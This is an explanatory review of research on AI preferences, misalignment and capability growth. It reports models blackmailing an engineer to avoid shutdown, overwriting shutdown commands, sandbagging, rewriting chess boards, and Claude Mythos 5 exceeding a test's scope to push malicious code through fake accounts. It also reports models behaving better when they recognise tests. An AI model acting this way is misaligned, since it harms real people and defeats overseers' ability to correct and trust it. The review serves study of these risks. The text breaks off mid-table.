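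P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. If x has an average of 1, y has an average of 0, and both have a spread of 1, the model should pick x about 76% of the time. The larger the model, the better this formula predicted its choices. Mazeika and colleagues could also recover much of the ranking from the internal activity of the larger models, which suggests that it is more than a pattern in their answers.

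The researchers also asked the models open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. More than 60% of the time, the largest models named the option they had ranked highest. This is some evidence that rankings from forced choices predict what a model will say in other settings, but the test did not measure how models act.

Some of the rankings were alarming. Mazeika and colleagues fitted curves showing how utility rose with the quantity of a good, such as human lives in a given country, then used them to calculate how much of one good equalled a given amount of another in utility. By this method, OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The researchers inferred the exchange rate without asking the model for it, and if asked directly, the model might deny preferring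 one country's people to another's.

Larger models were more strongly opposed to outcomes that would give them coercive power. Models moderately favoured other kinds of power, with no trend by size. Larger models were also more opposed to future changes in their own values, as instrumental convergence would predict, but Mazeika and colleagues caution that this does not show that current models actively resist such changes.

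These rankings persisted across translation into seven languages and changes of phrasing. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the task instead, asking five models to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. They compared these choices with ones made without a writing task. They used 50 outcomes and collected 122,500 choices from each model.

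Rankings of outcomes were broadly similar across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96, where 1 means identical. But on average, 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, and for the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate was 2.47 times the lowest. The amount of money that a model treated as equal to a human life could nearly double depending on the context. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death in six of seven world regions when writing a school essay, but in none when writing a news article.

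Rewording the question had far less effect than changing the context. In a companion test, models compared countries on traits such as democracy and how interesting their culture was. For one model, answers differed significantly in 37% of comparisons between contexts, 10% of comparisons between paraphrases, and 5% of comparisons between randomness settings. Chance alone would produce about 5% at the significance threshold used.

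The models' choices therefore depend on the task, but their underlying preferences may not. A speechwriter who works for two politicians makes different choices for each without changing their own values, and a model drafting a Reddit post may likewise choose what it predicts a Reddit user would choose. Trhlik and colleagues did not try to distinguish changes in a model's preferences from changes in what it infers its user expects. They also describe self-preservation as one of the least stable subjects, but three of their five models ranked the self-preservation outcomes the same way in every context. Their evidence of instability is stronger for human lives.

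Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context and the smallest model, Llama-8B, was the least. This seems to conflict with the finding that larger models are more coherent. Both could be true if capable models are very consistent within a task but adapt more between tasks. Five models are too few to establish a trend, however. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) raised a similar doubt about surveys of models' cultural values, whose results may partly reflect the design of the survey.

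Even a stable preference ranking may not affect what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) measured the preferences of seven models, then gave them work such as essays, grant abstracts and translations from Chinese, with a consequence attached that the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models judged the results without knowing which consequence applied, and found no reliable difference in quality. Plain instructions about effort did change the quality in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task, so the judges could detect a difference when there was one.

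Academics and non-profits have done much of the research on what AI systems want, and a fair amount is now known. Large models' answers fit a consistent broad ranking of outcomes. However, a precise exchange rate between lives has not been shown to be a fixed property of a model, and there is little evidence that models work towards the outcomes they rank highly.

### How training produces goals

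Developers want to know where a model's dispositions come from so that they can change them. One surprising finding is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned models, meaning that they trained finished models further, on a narrow set of examples in which an assistant wrote insecure computer code without telling the user. The models then gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. This did not happen when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on security. What the models learned seems to have depended on what the code implied about the assistant that wrote it.

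Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the effect as broad but uneven, with some test questions producing much worse answers than others. They could partly predict which questions these would be from the model's internal activity before the narrow training, so the outcome depends on the original model as well as the new examples. They also varied the learning schedule to see whether a model could learn the narrow task equally well without the wider damage, but found no strong case of this.

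In 2025, Anthropic researchers put models from several companies into fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI system with access to a company's email learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Some models blackmailed the engineer. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic later investigated why the company's Claude models had done this and what kind of training would stop it (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026).

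The researchers considered three explanations for the misbehaviour. Training meant to make Claude well-behaved might have rewarded it by accident, it might have spilled over from other training, such as training to make Claude more capable, or there might have been a gap in the safety training. They favoured the third. Nearly all the safety examples for Claude 4 were ordinary chats, and none showed a model using tools to carry out a task. They argue that the model, in an unfamiliar situation, treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, which includes a lot of science fiction about bad machines. In one of the dilemmas, the model misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

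The evidence for a gap is good, but the case against the spillover explanation is weaker. Kutasov and colleagues point out that behaviour kept improving during a later stage of reinforcement learning, but that stage used tasks aimed at harmlessness, so it could not show how training for capability affects behaviour.

Next they compared ways to fill the gap. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 behaved badly, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. A token is a piece of text, usually a word or part of one.

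| Extra training | Tokens | Bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | about 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples, with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Showing the model examples of the right behaviour helped surprisingly little, even though they closely resembled the tests. Showing it reasons helped far more. The advice examples are the most interesting because they differ so much from the tests. In them, a human faces the dilemma and the AI only talks about it. A model rewrote each answer in these examples to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. This step mattered a great deal, and without it the rate of bad behaviour was 19%.

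A low score can mislead if a model has practised on near-copies of the test. Kutasov and colleagues found that this training did not improve the model's results on separate, broader audits, while the model trained on advice did best on them overall. Anthropic had already run into the problem with a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Training on near-copies cut its blackmail to almost nothing, but in situations very different from the training examples it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

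Training on documents also worked. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on text about the constitution and on invented stories about AI systems that behave well, its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Most of the stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. The effect lasted through later reinforcement learning.

These experiments are strong evidence that developers can shape a model's dispositions in ways other than drilling particular behaviours, but they come from one company, which tested its own models on a few invented scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. They also found that models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, so the training had not fully taught the models to treat Claude's views as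 their own. Anthropic's interpretability team was more pessimistic when it changed its priorities in December 2026, writing that alignment training often generalises poorly.

In both Betley's result and Kutasov's, a model learned something broader than its training examples, and researchers found out how much broader only by testing it afterwards. Researchers can now change a model's dispositions quite reliably in experiments, but they are much less able to predict what else will change.

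### How dispositions show in action

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that people did not intend it to have. They thought people had read too much into some of the tests, including the blackmail scenario. They worked at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and they took the risk of scheming seriously but objected to the research methods.

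They compared this research with attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and many people took this as evidence of real language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace had high hopes for his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, but when he went through the recordings, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without realising it. Funding for the field collapsed after he published his results.

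Summerfield and colleagues saw the same reliance on striking anecdotes in research on AI. One of the best known is that GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and falsely told him it was blind to get him to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model.

Summerfield and colleagues also found that many studies had no proper control condition. In one study of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models did so. This could simply show that models follow instructions. In a chess study, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board position in 74% of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as hacking. But the study's definition of a hack also covered unexpected moves, which might just be bad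 moves.

Summerfield and colleagues' more serious criticism is of the theory. In one experiment, researchers told models to finish a set of maths problems and also to let themselves be shut down, and some models overwrote the shutdown command. Summerfield and colleagues ask readers to imagine a model that is told to recommend one dessert but also told that another is better. If it wavered between the two, nobody would see a threat to humanity, although the conflict has the same form. They also object to words such as "pretending" and "willing", because a model can play many characters, much as an actor can play a gangster without wanting to hurt anyone.

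These are good reasons to doubt claims about what models secretly want, but they are less reassuring about what models will do. Unlike an actor with a prop gun, a model connected to email or a company's servers can do real damage while playing a part. Kutasov explains the blackmail as the model continuing a dramatic story, which fits the comparison with an actor well, but Anthropic still thought the behaviour was worth fixing.

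An incident in July 2026 tested this point outside fiction. AISI was measuring how well models could carry out cyberattacks, with some safety filters off and access to the open internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, on 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. The technical report, as quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2026), records 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts at two challenges. As far as AISI knows, nobody was harmed.

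The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) reports that in the most serious run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

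AISI then reran the situation in a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, found that the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

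This evidence addresses several of the objections Summerfield and colleagues raised a year earlier. AISI has counts as well as a vivid story, and its researchers compared what the model did in simulated reruns with what it said when they questioned it. The original targets were real, and nobody had written a scenario that left the model only one option. The conditions were still unusual, because the task was to attack something and the filters were off. The rate of nine in 43 is therefore weak evidence of how often the model would do this in ordinary use.

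The evidence about what Mythos 5 "knew" is weaker than the evidence about what it did. Summerfield and colleagues had warned that a model's ability to classify a conversation as a test when asked does not prove that it has this in mind during a test. Similarly, Mythos 5's correct answer about harm when asked does not prove that the answer played any part in its decision to attack. But if it played no part, that is also a problem, because developers would like to learn about a model's values by asking it questions, and here the answers were a poor guide to its actions.

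The incident also offers some evidence on the arguments about power. Nothing published about it suggests that the model wanted power for its own sake. It used harmful means to pursue a goal that people had given it. Thorstad had objected that an agent's other concerns may hold it back. Mythos 5 could state such a concern, but in these runs the concern did not hold it back.

AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less often and were more likely to say that they were in a test. The improvement could come from better training or from a greater ability to recognise tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is correct. If a model behaved well only when it detected a test, every test in this section would be less informative. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that evaluators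 should treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Companies now routinely look for such behaviour. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company will track and disclose it, and came with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. Anthropic's alignment blog lists case studies in which models from several developers sabotaged code and assisted fraud. The claim that nobody studies how AI systems behave when their instructions run out is out of date.

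### Questions with few studies

Researchers have done much less work on how goals would change in systems far more capable than today's. Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence about how their methods scale. They ran most of their experiments on two of Anthropic's smaller model classes. They later used the methods on larger models and saw improvements, but this was not a controlled comparison.

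The nearest thing to direct evidence comes from Mazeika and colleagues, who found mixed trends across 23 models: larger models were less favourable to coercive power but more opposed to changes in their values. The researchers measured capability with a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Scores on that test cannot exceed 100%, so the trends cannot be extrapolated to a system that far outperforms people.

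Theory has a similar gap. Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet formally understand whether, when or why agents that seek power tend to disempower others, which is the part of the argument that matters most to people. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found little work in their review on what happens to a system's goals when it can rewrite its own code, and Silva found few conference papers on scheming or agent foundations.

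Researchers who admit to a gap are describing only their own study, so others may be working on the same questions. Companies may also have unpublished results on unreleased models. Part of the gap is unavoidable, because nobody can experiment on a system that does not exist yet.

Some of the missing studies could be done now. A team could give the same training on advice and stories to a series of models that differ only in size, and measure how the effect changes with size. This would show whether today's methods become more or less effective as models grow, though it would not settle what a vastly more capable system would want. The obstacle is access, because a few companies own the largest models and the computers needed to train them.

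## What is now known about how intelligence is built and grows

To study how a system's goals would change as it became more capable, researchers also have to decide what "more capable" means. Since 2007 they have proposed several precise definitions of intelligence and analysed test scores from hundreds of models. They also have a simple mathematical model of how AI could speed up AI research, but some of the data needed to use it is available only to AI companies.

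### What intelligence is

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter set out to define intelligence in a way that would cover people and any possible machine. They picture an agent that acts in an environment and receives observations and rewards in return. The environment could be a maze, a chessboard or a stock market. An agent's intelligence is how well it does across all of them:

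Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its intelligence. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward stays between 0 and 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is that environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.

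The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit needed to describe the environment, so simple environments contribute most to the score. A reward of 0.9 in an environment that takes 3 bits to describe adds 0.9/8, or about 0.11, to an agent's score. The same reward in a 10-bit environment adds less than 0.001.

Legg and Hutter justify these weights with Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the data is the best. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their focus on decisions in many environments but rejects this use of the razor. With these weights, an agent could get a high score by mastering toy puzzles while failing at medicine or diplomacy, which take far more bits to describe.

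Nobody can calculate the score exactly either. Legg and Veness (2011) explain in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that the measure is only "asymptotically computable", meaning that a program can get closer and closer to the true value but cannot tell how close it is. They instead built a prototype that tests agents on a sample of randomly generated environments.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. He objects to measuring it by performance. With enough training data, a developer can make a system skilled at almost any task, so skill alone reveals little about the system. Chollet's measure accounts for the system's priors (what its designers built in), its experience, and how far the new tasks differ from what it has already seen. If two programs start with the same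 built-in knowledge and reach the same standard at chess, one after a thousand games and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent by this measure.

Chollet's ARC-AGI tests put this into practice with visual puzzles that most people find easy and that a system cannot solve from memory. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a test may measure only aptitude for one kind of puzzle. It also criticizes some performance-based definitions for being so loose that existing systems already meet them.

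*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's. To measure this, Hendrycks and colleagues use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which most modern IQ tests draw on. The theory arranges human abilities in three levels, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. The researchers test ten broad abilities, each worth a tenth of the total score, and a score of 100% means AGI.

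Adding up the scores can hide a serious weakness. A system with perfect scores on nine abilities and no working memory would get 90%, although a person with no working memory could hardly hold a job. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) therefore uses a range of averages, some of which fall sharply when any one score is low. One of them, the geometric mean, multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, which gives this system zero.

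A chess program does badly by all these standards, but they give different results for a language model trained on much of the internet. Hendrycks and colleagues give it full credit for what it knows and can do, while Chollet would mark it down for how much training data it needed. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* also points out that neither definition makes clear whether answering prompts well is enough, or whether a general intelligence must set its own goals. Developers can therefore learn little about a system's motivations from a high score on either.

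### One ability or many

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even if the tests look unrelated. He proposed a single underlying ability, *g*, to explain this. Researchers have applied his method to AI, treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark (a standard set of questions) as a test.

The method starts with a table of correlations between the tests. It then looks for the one weighted sum of test scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. If all K tests correlate with one another to the same degree r, this first component accounts for a share of the variance equal to

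(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

With five tests and a correlation of 0.8, the share of variance is 84%. With no correlation it is 20%, because each of five unrelated tests accounts for a fifth of the variance. A high share from a short list of tests is therefore less impressive than it looks. Factor analysis, a closely related method, first sets aside the variation specific to each test.

Studies of language models nearly always find a large common factor. Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) reports one that accounted for 66% of the variance across 591 models and 12 benchmarks, compared with 40% to 50% in typical human samples. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) reports the same share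 for eight tests in Danish. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes one study that instead found three factors, for language modelling, comprehension and reasoning, though these also correlated with one another.

The highest figure, 90%, comes from *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), which used five benchmarks and only 19 models. On four of those benchmarks, the common factor's share fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released after September 2024, when companies began to release models trained to reason at length before answering. This suggests that the new training improved mathematics more than general knowledge, which weakened the correlation between them. However, the 64% is based on four models, so one unusual model could account for much of the drop.

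Even a large and stable common factor would not show that models have a single general ability. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed how such a factor can appear without one. Suppose a mind has no general ability, only 100 independent skills, and each test draws on a random half of them. Any two tests will share about 25 of their 50 skills, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. With ten such tests, the formula gives a first component of 55%, about as large as the common factor in people.

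There are other reasons why language models' test scores share a common factor. Most companies train on overlapping collections of internet text, and a company with more money can improve its model at everything at once. Krakauer notes that time has the same effect, because early models do badly on every test and later ones do well on all of them. Shoe size correlates with vocabulary for a similar reason in a school with pupils aged 5 to 15. Ilić and Gignac also thought that their benchmarks were too alike, and they declined to call their factor general intelligence partly because they had no tests of spatial ability.

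A common statistical factor lets researchers predict a model's score on one familiar test from its scores on others, as long as companies keep building models in much the same way. Because the factor need not reflect a shared mechanism, the prediction can fail if a new training method raises some skills but not others. For the same reason, the factor does not rule out Drexler's proposal, since a company might be able to build strong services for particular tasks without raising every other ability.

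### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most tests become useless within a few years because every leading model gets nearly full marks. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index joins many tests into one scale so that old and new models can appear on the same chart. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* traces the method to item response theory, which examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, then chooses the values that best fit this formula:

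expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If its capability is 2 units higher and the slope is 1, it should score about 88%. Models don't all have to take the same tests, as long as the sets of tests they take overlap. If one model took tests 1 and 2 and another took tests 2 and 3, they can be compared through test 2. Epoch then rescales the results so that GPT-5 scores 150.

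Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scores about 154 (margin of error 152 to 158) in the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174. Scores also change as new results come in. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* put GPT-6 Astra at 166 in September 2026, and by November Epoch had it at 169.

The index can't be used to determine whether intelligence is one ability, because Epoch assumes a single capability number for each model before fitting the data. It also has no natural unit. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability works like a thermometer, on which each extra degree is the same amount of warmth. A rise from 150 to 160 on the index multiplies the odds of success on a given question by as much as a rise from 160 to 170, but nobody knows whether the two are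 equal gains in ability. Claims that AI is improving exponentially, or has stalled, depend on which measure is used.

With that caution, Epoch found that the record score has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. In November 2026 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, broke the trend down by company. OpenAI's models began improving faster in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did so only in late 2025, by a similar factor of about two. Some people took the second change as a sign that AI was now accelerating AI research. Nostalgebraist suggests instead that Anthropic was late in scaling up the same kind of training. If AI were accelerating AI research, one would expect a company to speed up repeatedly, and so far each of these two has done so once.

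### How much progress comes from software

Companies can improve a model by using more computing power (usually called compute) or by using it better, through new algorithms, cleaner data and improved training methods. Researchers call these improvements software progress.

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Outsiders had previously had to guess, and public estimates had typically been too high. The 10^26 figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows the first stage of training, according to a clarification cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Kaplan concluded that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities,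 though he still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Kaplan was replying to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed that companies pace themselves by pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Loss is a poor guide to how well the finished model performs. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives Kaplan's examples, scored on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index.

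| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 140 |
| GPT-4.5 | better than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | worse than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

The ten-point gain between Claude 3.5 and 3.7 came almost entirely from later training. The companies measure loss on different texts, so their figures can't be compared across companies, but each comparison here is within one company.

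Pretraining loss can also start falling faster without a similar change in capabilities. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed 13 OpenAI models for METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Capability measures have shown no matching jump, as Radar Digital notes, and researchers disagree about why.

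Software progress has several parts, including better data and better model designs. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of public datasets and public model designs from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient in six years, or slightly less than a doubling a year on average.

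Estimates for leading models are far higher. Epoch AI combines its index with records of training compute to isolate the contribution of software, and related work puts the gain from software at about sixfold a year. Patel and Han's experiments used only public methods and left out reinforcement learning. Also, some improvements that hardly help small models greatly improve large ones. This dependence on model size affects predictions of how fast AI could improve itself.

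### When research feeds on itself

Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion was verbal. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, Daniel Eth and others have since turned it into a mathematical model with one crucial number, r. Each time the total research ever done on AI software doubles, software efficiency doubles r times. If r is 2, doubling total research makes software four times as efficient. If r is 0.5, total research must quadruple to make software twice as efficient.

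As long as people do the research, the amount done depends on how many researchers companies can hire. The model covers the period after AI systems have taken over all of the research, with the stock of chips fixed. Each doubling of software efficiency then lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips.

Suppose the first doubling of efficiency after full automation takes six months. If r is 2, each further doubling requires total research to grow by a factor of 1.41, so it needs 1.41 times as much new research as the doubling before. But the workforce is now twice as large, so the second doubling takes 1.41/2, or 71%, of the time, which is about four months. If r is 0.5, each doubling needs four times as much new research as the last, so a workforce twice as large takes twice as long, or a year.

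| Doubling of software efficiency | Time if r = 2 | Time if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 4.2 months | 12 months |
| Third | 3 months | 24 months |
| Fourth | 2.1 months | 48 months |

If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes six months. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Taken literally, the column for r = 2 reaches infinitely many doublings in under 21 months, which is impossible. Software must approach physical limits at some point, and r must then fall below 1. No one knows how many doublings would happen before then.

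*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reviews the estimates of r. Its co-authors include Davidson, Eth, Pachocki and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The main figures come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who compared past gains in efficiency with growth in the number of researchers in three areas of AI. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% intervals are wide. Two of the three extend below 1, one to 0.38.

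Chan and colleagues then work out how fast progress could go. They use a more general equation,

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

where A is the quality of the software and E is research effort. The exponent λ describes how much faster research goes when more researchers work on it, and β describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The crucial number r is λ/β. Averaging the three areas gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4 and each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months. A year's progress at today's pace would then take five weeks.

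The λ of 1.40 looks odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, even though Chan and colleagues expect extra researchers to duplicate one another's work. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, each doubling takes 82% as long as the last and the tenfold speed-up arrives after about 23 months. The result therefore depends little on λ but heavily on whether r exceeds 1.

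The difficulty of measuring intelligence also makes r hard to estimate. Doubling efficiency gives a company twice as many copies of the same AI researcher, which is easy to count, but nobody knows how many extra copies a cleverer researcher is worth. Chan and colleagues observe that a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius, in which case the usual estimates of r are too low.

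They could also be too high. Past gains in efficiency came while companies were rapidly adding compute, and some algorithms work better in larger training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A company's 2026 model uses 3 × 10^25 operations, and matching it with 2025 methods would have taken 10^26, so the apparent gain is 3.3 times. When the company tests the 2026 methods with 10^25 operations, the 2025 methods need 2.5 × 10^25 to match them, so the gain at a fixed scale is only 2.5 times.

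On these numbers, the growth rate of efficiency and r both fall by about a quarter, which would lower an estimate of 1.4 to just above 1. Davidson still expects the true correction to be small, because he guesses that companies compare methods every few months and that compute grows little between comparisons. He wants companies to publish the results that would settle the question.

### Whether computing power limits the feedback

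The most serious objection to the model is that researchers need experiments as well as ideas. If a company can afford 50 large experiments a year, a million AI researchers could choose and analyse those experiments better but could not run 500.

How much a shortage of compute would slow AI research depends on whether extra thinking can replace extra compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate this using data from AI companies, and the result depends on how large experiments have to be. In the paper's main model, thinking and compute are strong substitutes, so research could accelerate without many more chips. A second model accounts for the growing size of experiments on leading AI models. In that model the two are strong complements, and more thinking adds almost nothing without more compute. More efficient software does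 not automatically help, because companies tend to use the savings to build larger models, which require larger experiments.

Researchers can often extrapolate from small experiments to large AI systems, which favours the first model. Improvements that only show up at large scale favour the second. The question is still open, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives wide ranges for its estimates. Its measure of how easily research tasks can replace one another has a central value of 0.61 and a range from 0, where each task is indispensable, to 0.83. It also attributes 46% of recent growth in the length of tasks that models can complete to software, with a range of 31% to 71%.

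Training takes time too. The longest runs last three months or more, and in the example with r = 2, the fourth doubling would have to take less time than that. Companies can partly avoid this delay by improving a finished model instead of training a new one.

Today's speed-ups are modest by comparison. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI tools make engineering at a leading company 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is only one part of research, and experiments still need compute. No company has reached the full automation that the feedback model describes, but automation is advancing quickly. Chan and colleagues report that AI completed 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

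They also estimate how large an automated workforce could be. OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day, and models use around 500,000 on a task that would take a person a working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for error. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models.

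In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson estimates about a 60% chance that such an explosion would fit more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. These are informed guesses. The published evidence makes an explosion a serious possibility, but it does not yet establish the condition that matters, which is that r is above 1 when compute stays fixed.

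### What companies study and what few people study

Much of this knowledge exists because companies need it to do business. Before an expensive training run, they want to know what it will produce, so they study scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as models, data and compute grow. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (Kaplan et al., 2020) was one of the first such studies. Benchmarks help companies sell models, and more efficient algorithms cut their costs. Donors therefore have little reason to fund more work on any of these.

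However, the companies often keep their results private. Chan and colleagues say a better estimate of r would need data on how companies divide their research budgets among people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Only the companies have those figures, so greater disclosure would help more with this question than additional specialists would.

Far fewer people study why training gives a model the abilities it has, and in what order they appear. A scaling law predicts the loss but not which skills a lower loss will bring. The mathematics needed to explain that is still at an early stage, and the clearest successes involve very small networks. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), by Neel Nanda and colleagues, describes one. They trained a network to do addition that wraps around, as hours do on a clock, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. It first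 memorised its examples and failed on new ones. Much later, its scores on new sums rose suddenly. By examining the network's internals, the researchers found that it had been gradually building a general method out of trigonometry well before the jump.

If dangerous abilities form in the same way, developers might be able to notice one forming before any test detects it. Researchers have found it much harder to explain large models in this detail, and experiments by outsiders are usually tiny. Patel and Han used at most 10^19 operations per model, ten million times fewer than the 10^26 in Kaplan's figures. Some of the effects that matter most may not appear at that scale.

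## Why universities and companies leave some questions unstudied

Limited access to the largest models explains some of the gaps in research. But philosophers can work on the theory of goals without a data centre, and very few people do so full-time. One reason is that whoever pays for safety research usually gets only a small part of the benefit.

### Safety results as public goods

A public good is something that any number of people can use without depleting it, and that its producer cannot easily withhold from others. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) applies the idea to benchmarks. Regulators, customers and rival developers all benefit from a good public test, although only one organisation paid for it. The same would be true of a published method for detecting hidden goals in a model.

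Suppose five companies build similar models, and each could fund safety projects that cost $10 million apiece. They publish the results, so everyone benefits. Each project is worth half as much as the one before. The figures below are invented and in millions of dollars.

| Project | Cost | Benefit to one company | Benefit to all five | Benefit to companies and public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 12 | 60 | 120 |
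| Second | 10 | 6 | 30 | 60 |
| Third | 10 | 3 | 15 | 30 |
| Fourth | 10 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 15 |

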